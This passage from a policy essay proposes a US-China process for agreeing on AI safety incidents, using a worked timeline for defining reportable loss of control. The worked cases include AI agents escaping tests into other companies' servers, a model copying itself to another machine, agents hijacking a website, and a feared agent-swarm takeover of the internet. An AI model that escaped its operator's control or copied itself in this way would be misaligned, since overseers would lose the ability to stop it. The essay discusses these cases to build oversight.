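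Former American officials make a similar argument about AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu calls talks a form of "self-preservation" for the United States because they show where China is going with AI and how it has succeeded and failed. Without talks, Chu says, Americans could not understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may reassure a sceptic in Congress, but it also gives a Chinese official who reads it a good reason to send only instructed delegates.

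Talks give a rival extra time only if the other side holds back because of them. In 2026 the White House avoided blacklisting DeepSeek so as not to raise tensions, which fits the sceptics' argument. But it also tightened its chip rules on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

Some rivals gain more respectability from scientific contact than others. According to Hryn'ova, Vladimir Putin visited JINR in June 2024 for a meeting on defence and security, so critics can argue that CERN's partnership with JINR lends some prestige to Russia's war effort. China gains less from a meeting about AI accidents, since it already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and regular summits with the American president.

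### Companies at the table

Officials on either side may know less about frontier AI than the companies that build it. The Royal Society and AAAS point out that governments tightly controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies control AI. Some companies already conduct a kind of diplomacy. Microsoft, for example, has staff in several capitals to deal with the UN and the European Union. Denmark opened an embassy to the technology industry in Palo Alto, California, in 2017.

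The experts whom Ebner and colleagues surveyed ranked companies lowest among the groups involved in AI governance, largely because of their profit motive and secrecy. Ebner and colleagues still want companies to take part, but represented by the teams that develop models rather than by policy staff. If asked why a safeguard failed, a policy officer would have to go back and ask an engineer.

Companies could take part through Track 2 meetings, which their employees already attend and where they can speak fairly freely but can't make commitments on anyone's behalf. Governments could also bring company engineers to official talks as advisers, as the Americans and Soviets did with weapons specialists in 1987, though those specialists worked for government laboratories and had no products to sell. Or engineers from competing companies could sit on one expert panel and correct each other, as they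 do for the ozone treaty.

A government could also get the knowledge without including the companies in the talks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier AI company with employee-like access, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which has committed to this step. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators could brief a delegation before it meets the other side, but they would still need permission to tell a foreign government anything.

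### How China received the call for a slowdown

Amodei's essay, published on 12 September 2026, is also an example of a company making a diplomatic proposal itself. Amodei argued that developers should slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can catch up. One reason he gave was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. In the last step of his plan, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed.

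But Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" and called for continued limits on chip sales to China (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On 15 September, Guo added that no single country or enterprise could develop effective solutions alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)).

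In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argued that Americans who wanted to slow AI development and those who did not shared the aim of containing China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power.

Some American critics were suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race between companies is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down together, even when its concern is sincere.

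China might have been more receptive to a government proposal that did not mention chips, but probably not by much. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that rules should make AI trustworthy instead of holding it back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, says Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International, 2026, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*).

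China opposed a slowdown but did not deny that AI is dangerous. It had recently updated its framework for AI risks, and the head of its Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on preventing them. The presidents agreed on their dialogue and incident channel less than two weeks after Guo's first remarks. Companies can probably help most by supplying facts for such talks, rather than announcing what rival governments should agree to.

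### States outside the room

Two-power talks also leave out most of the countries that would suffer from a failure. In one of the 2026 AI breakouts cited by the German Marshall Fund, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Germany is not part of the US–China incident channel, and nothing published requires either government to warn it.

China itself made this objection three months before agreeing to a bilateral dialogue with another major country. In June 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

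Small groups settle matters faster. If each government independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a text, two governments would both accept it 90 per cent of the time, ten would all accept it 60 per cent of the time, and all 193 UN members would accept it about once in 20,000 attempts. Real governments bargain and follow each other's lead, so the UN does better, but every extra veto makes agreement harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a treaty based on a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the size of training runs, ban dangerous research and verify compliance, because its members don't trust each other.

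The history of nuclear agreements supports both views. After years of trying, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the limited test ban in ten days in July 1963, and more than a hundred countries signed it within months. But France and China, which had not helped write it, refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two superpowers had largely drafted, as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and later built nuclear weapons of its own.

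Talks among a small group work best when nobody outside the group can cause the danger. Frontier AI comes closer to meeting this condition than dangerous pathogens do, although less so each year because of open-weight models.

Excluded countries may also refuse to help later. The Royal Society and AAAS write that poorer countries' trouble getting COVID-19 vaccines undermined their trust and damaged international relations. Regional bodies could represent such countries without adding many delegations to the talks. The African Union has a common framework for AI, so it could speak for its members on some questions. Ebner and colleagues found no equivalent in Latin America, which also depends heavily on foreign technology companies.

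### Politics at home

Even without a quarrel, governments may lose interest in a process or lose the people who ran it. When the American and Chinese armed forces resumed high-level contact in December 2023, General Charles Brown spoke by video with General Liu Zhenli. President Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025, and China put Liu under investigation in January 2026. Purges are harder to plan for than elections, which remove officials on a known schedule, and a former colleague of a purged officer may be afraid to mention the old contacts.

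Ministries also need staff who can understand what scientists tell them. The Royal Society and AAAS report that several countries have expanded the role of science attachés in their embassies and that more diplomats now have full scientific training. In the United States, by contrast, the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees in July 2025, a few months after staff in its science cooperation office learned that the office would probably close. A foreign ministry without specialists may have to ask the companies that make AI models whether a paper on testing those models is right.

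Politicians can lose support at home for holding talks with a rival, especially if the talks seem to involve restraint. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China. Scott Bessent had said a week earlier that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress (2026)). Su's remark that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies suggests that Bessent may be right. But neither government has said what it would do if the other agreed to pause and allowed checks. Officials could ask this privately in an unofficial dialogue, with much less political risk.

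Leaders sometimes win support for an agreement by making concessions to its opponents. To get the 1963 test ban through the Senate, President Kennedy promised the military a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and about two thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. Bessent's speech of 10 November 2026 also offered something to both supporters and opponents of the talks. He set out plans for the AI dialogue and warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The chip rule that took effect nine days later may also have made the talks easier to defend in Washington, though no official has said this was its purpose.

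## A complete process, followed through for one risk

To survive such pressures, a process would need rules for when talks go badly as well as when they go well. Published designs mostly specify what will be discussed and who will take part, and they rarely require a government to respond to its own experts.

### Published designs

The broadest proposals don't specify how to carry them out. In their 2025 recommendations, the Royal Society and AAAS ask scientists to meet regularly with diplomats, to be open about whether they are advising or making policy, and to learn about security risks. They propose no new body or deadlines. This is reasonable in a report meant for every country and subject, but a minister who agreed with all of it would still not know whom to appoint.

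*Anticipatory Science Diplomacy* (Gual Soler, 2025) describes the method of GESDA, a private foundation in Geneva. GESDA forecasts which scientific advances will matter in 5, 10 and 25 years, brings scientists and diplomats together early, tests solutions on a small scale and trains leaders. "Coalitions of the willing" can go ahead when there is no global agreement. GESDA used this method to start the Open Quantum Institute, which aims to give more people access to quantum computing. However, the members of such a coalition already want to cooperate, which rivals often don't.

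Other proposals concern the links between tracks. Gluckman's *Building bridges through science diplomacy* argues that Track 1 and Track 2 can inform each other better only if foreign ministries have science advisers with good connections to scientists at home. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) calls for routine Track 2 meetings, measures of their effectiveness and "tight feedback loops" with Track 1. Either idea would help a question reach a ministry, but the ministry could still ignore it. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* describes a twice-yearly forum where organisers of unofficial dialogues coordinate, which connects the dialogues to each other rather than to governments.

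Proposals for AI are more specific. Ebner and colleagues recommend shared risk categories and incident reporting, both non-binding. They leave the choice of a lead organisation to later research, but suggest the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Fort (2024) writes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that some large American companies have dropped out of the ITU's standards work, so it may be a poor choice for a process that needs American developers. Fort also calls for a "multi-track system", but means that different groups of countries would write different AI safety standards.

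*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, contains the closest published design to a full process. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. They would define AI incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The design is based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024. The published summary of the design includes no deadline for governments to reply and no protection against a similar suspension.

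A design also needs suitable people to run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. The US government's main centre for testing AI models, CAISI in the Commerce Department, cannot control their release. Its nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of institutions that does no testing itself, although some of its members do. The Asia Society argues that if leaders endorse talks without closing this gap, they get "a channel rather than a process".

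### An illustrative design

The design in the table is an illustration that no government has proposed. It uses the United States and China as the two rivals.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Founding mandate | Both leaders sign a two-page text in both languages. It covers loss of control over AI systems, excludes chip exports and the copying of models, and lasts four years. |
| Steering group | Three officials from each side: one with access to the leader, one from a body that works with AI developers, and one diplomat. It meets every two months and decides by agreement. |
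| Secretariat | Two people from each country, with an office in Singapore. They translate, keep the files and track deadlines. |
| Unofficial dialogue | About 20 scientists, company engineers and former officials. It answers questions from the steering group and can propose its own. |
| Expert group | Five government-appointed specialists from each side, who may record dissents. |
| Assessment cycle | Independent authors publish a yearly report and short notes in between. Each finding has an expiry date. |
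| Alert channel | Duty officers in both capitals at all hours, using a set message format. |
| Confidentiality | Each paper is public, for participants only, or for the two governments only. Nobody brings model weights, attack methods or details of military systems. |
| Duty to reply | Each government has 60 days to accept a finding, reject it with reasons or send back a specific question. The secretariat publishes whether it replied. |
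| Continuity | A dispute can stop the steering group, but only a leader can stop the expert group or the alert channel, in writing and with 90 days' notice. |

Sixty days gives several agencies time to comment while the models under discussion are still in use, and missing the deadline carries no penalty except embarrassment.

The continuity rule means that whoever wants to stop the talks has to act. In an ordinary dialogue, an angry ministry can end the talks by not setting a date for the next meeting. Under the rule, the dates are already set, and a leader has to sign a letter to cancel them. A leader can still refuse to send experts.

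Keeping chips off the agenda would also protect the talks. The United States left chips out of its own alert proposal, Stanciuc reported. The present AI dialogue is more exposed because it grew out of trade talks. At the September summit the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, the Associated Press reported. A separate mandate would free the AI talks from that timetable.

The process would be cheap. If the unofficial dialogue meets twice a year and the expert group four times, the six meetings would cost $0.6 million to $1.8 million a year, plus the cost of the secretariat and the duty officers. This assumes that each meeting costs between $100,000 and $300,000, the range Founders Pledge gives for unofficial dialogues.

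### One question, from January to December

Suppose the two leaders sign the mandate in December and want to know what counts as a reportable loss of control over an AI system. This is an ambitious choice of topic, because the Asia Society expects talks to begin with cyberattacks and biological misuse, and to reach loss of control only in the most optimistic case.

| Month | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
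|---|---|---|---|
| January | Existing definitions and reports of past breaches | Steering group | One written question |
| February–March | The question and a dozen cases | Nobody; two chairs record the discussion | Two draft definitions and a list of disagreements |
| April–June | The drafts and 120 test cases | Expert group | One definition, with any dissents |
| July | The definition and published evidence | Assessment authors | A note on how common such events are and who could detect them |
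| August–September | The definition and the note | Each government | Formal replies |
| October | The replies and a draft message form | Steering group | Results of a drill |
| November | An unrelated dispute | Each leader | Talks that continue or stop |
| December | The drill results and remaining objections | Both leaders | A definition in force |

In January the steering group starts from existing work. The Asia Society considers China's AI Safety Governance Framework a natural reference document, because its 2025 version covers loss of control and grades risks by severity. The OECD has reviewed how people define AI incidents. The officials use such material to write a question that experts can answer, such as "Which events show that an operator has lost control of an AI system in a way the other country needs to know about within a day?" They could easily turn the question into a list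 of grievances. American officials may want to include Chinese hacking, and Chinese officials may want to include online content that threatens political stability. The mandate helps prevent this by limiting the subject to events that nobody ordered.

In February and March, participants in the unofficial dialogue test definitions on difficult cases. In one, an AI agent breaks out of a test and enters another company's servers. In another, a model copies itself to a second machine in the same laboratory, and the operator deletes the copy within a minute. In a third, a criminal tells a model to attack a port and it does so, which means the model is under the criminal's control. Participants draft one definition based on what the system did and another based on the harm it caused.

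The dialogue could fail if participants spend their time on how the breakouts worked, since those details might help others repeat them. *Topics for Track IIs*, by the American think tank IAPS, suggests safer subjects, including anomaly detection (noticing when a system behaves hazardously). The dialogue could also fail if every delegate has instructions, since the list of disagreements would then contain only official positions.

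The expert group tests the drafts from April to June. Each national team reads the same 60 short cases and decides, without seeing the other's answers, which ones it would report. Suppose both teams would report 12 cases, neither would report 36, the Americans alone would report nine, and the Chinese alone three. They agree on 48 of the 60 cases, or 80 per cent, but 36 of those are easy cases that neither team would report. Of the 24 cases that at least one team would report, they agree on only half.

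The experts then look at the 12 cases that divided them. Most are breakouts that never left the developer's own network. The teams agree to put these in a quarterly summary instead of sending urgent alerts. They repeat the exercise with 60 new cases, because they might remember their earlier answers. This time they agree on 16 of the 20 cases that at least one team would report. The resulting definition makes an event reportable if it meets all three conditions below.

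1. An AI system takes actions that its operator did not authorise.
2. It reaches computers outside the operator's control, or keeps running after the operator tries to stop it.
3. The effects could reach the other country.

The Hugging Face breach of 2026 would probably meet all three. The copied model would go into the quarterly summary, and the port attack would need another kind of alert. But the port's staff could not tell at first whether a criminal had given the order, so the definition works better for the country where the system is running than for the victim. The expert group could also fail as the seismologists did in 1959, with each team choosing the definition that suits its government. Testing the definitions on cases makes this easier to spot, since a team that changes its answers depending on whose model it is will contradict itself.

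In July the assessment authors check whether anyone could apply the definition. They may find little evidence that anyone could. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, still lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research priority. Companies may not tell governments enough either. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company said it "aims" to share information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noted after a workshop in Singapore that punishing companies for what they report may make them less open. If the process fails at this stage, it will probably be because no company ever applies the definition, even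 though it is sound.

The governments have August and September to reply, and they must settle more than the definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in designing these systems. The experts have dealt with two, the type of incident and how far the harm must have gone. The governments still have to decide the purpose of reporting, who sends and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether those who report can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

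In Washington, the Treasury might accept the text while intelligence agencies object. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry cannot commit the bodies that supervise AI developers. The easiest response would be a polite letter promising further study. Under the mandate, such a letter does not count as a reply, and the secretariat would publish that it had received none. If Washington instead accepts the text and Beijing asks whether it covers military systems, the steering group could leave those systems to the planned arrangements for military crisis communications.

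In October the duty officers hold a drill. Each side sends ten messages marked as exercises, three of which describe events that do not meet the definition. The steering group learns how long each acknowledgement took and whether the receiving officer classified the event correctly. Some messages should arrive without notice, because a drill at an agreed hour shows little about how officers would respond at three in the morning on a public holiday.

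Then, in November, the United States blacklists a Chinese AI company, and China cancels the steering group's meeting. The expert group still meets online as planned, and the duty officers keep working. Nobody can approve anything new, so the definition remains unapproved. If the Chinese specialists miss the call and their leader has not sent a letter, China has broken the mandate. The rule cannot prevent such a breach, but it makes one easy to identify.

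If relations recover enough for the steering group to meet in December, the leaders can approve the definition for a year. After that, it stays in force until they agree on a new one, because the alert channel would have no trigger if the definition expired. The last step could fail if each government publishes its own version, as both did in September 2026. Publishing a single text in both languages would avoid that.

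This timetable is optimistic. The Asia Society thinks building a working arrangement will take at least one to two years, and a failure at any stage would add months.

### Two states, a small group or the UN

The same process could include more countries. The table compares the two-state version with a version for about ten countries that build or test advanced AI, including both rivals, and a version open to all UN members.

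| | Two states | About ten capable states | UN-based process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a year at best | Perhaps two years | Usually several years |
| Legitimacy | Low elsewhere | Moderate | High |
| Leakage risk | Lowest, though each side may fear the other most | Higher, since more agencies hold each paper | Highest; safe only for public material |
| Resistance to suspension | Weak, since either side can stop it | Moderate, since the others can continue without a rival | Strong on paper, but a major power can stay away |

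Fort made a similar comparison for AI safety standards. A forum that included the United States and China scored high on expertise and medium on both legitimacy and responsiveness. A global forum scored high on legitimacy but low on expertise and responsiveness. Fort thinks the US–China format suits plans for responding to incidents, which is close to the task here. The fastest group in Fort's comparison contained only the United States and its partners, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a group of ten countries that includes China could move.

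A UN-based process can be fast after a disaster. The Chernobyl accident happened in April 1986, and by September governments had used the International Atomic Energy Agency to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They moved this quickly partly because they left the trigger vague. A country must report a release that could be "of radiological safety significance for another State", but the convention sets no numerical threshold. AI negotiators could also agree on a vague trigger after a bad enough accident, but governments would then have to argue about its definition during the next one.

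Alert channels also become more complicated as more countries join. Two countries need only one line, but if every pair had its own, ten countries would need 45 and the 193 UN members would need 18,528. A large group would therefore need a central office to relay warnings, which might delay them and would give one more institution access to them.

The UN could be more useful for spreading a definition than for writing it. According to a UN transcript, Costa Rica has proposed that countries work on shared terms and compatible incident reporting before the 2027 Global Dialogue. The UN's scientific panel could also update the evidence more often than once a year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the panel's working groups report twice a year and that each include up to three experts with ties to industry.

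The two-state version looks like the best place to start on this question, because the two countries build most frontier AI and already have an agreed channel that needs a definition. They should publish the draft in July and let other countries comment before they reply to it themselves. Otherwise those other countries may reject it as the work of the two countries most likely to cause the accidents.

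### What could start without a treaty

Almost every part of this design could start without a ratified treaty. The 1963 hotline rested on a memorandum, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement did not need a vote in the US Senate. Leaders can sign a mandate, appoint experts and promise to reply within 60 days on their own authority. The unofficial work could begin even sooner, because it doesn't need a mandate. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Concordia AI has counted 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, and any of them could take up the question. ChinaTalk also advises the governments to begin with a working group on one or two narrow subjects.

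Some parts would need new laws or permissions. Each country would probably have to require its developers to report incidents quickly. American participants might need export licences for some technical exchanges, and Singapore would have to agree to host the secretariat. Inspections of data centres, which this design leaves out, would probably need a treaty.

A process without a treaty is easier to start, but the next president could end it with a letter. A treaty would be harder to leave, but two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and the definition might be out of date by the time of the vote. Negotiators could put the duty to notify in the treaty and the definition in an annex that governments can revise on expert advice, much as they adjust the limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
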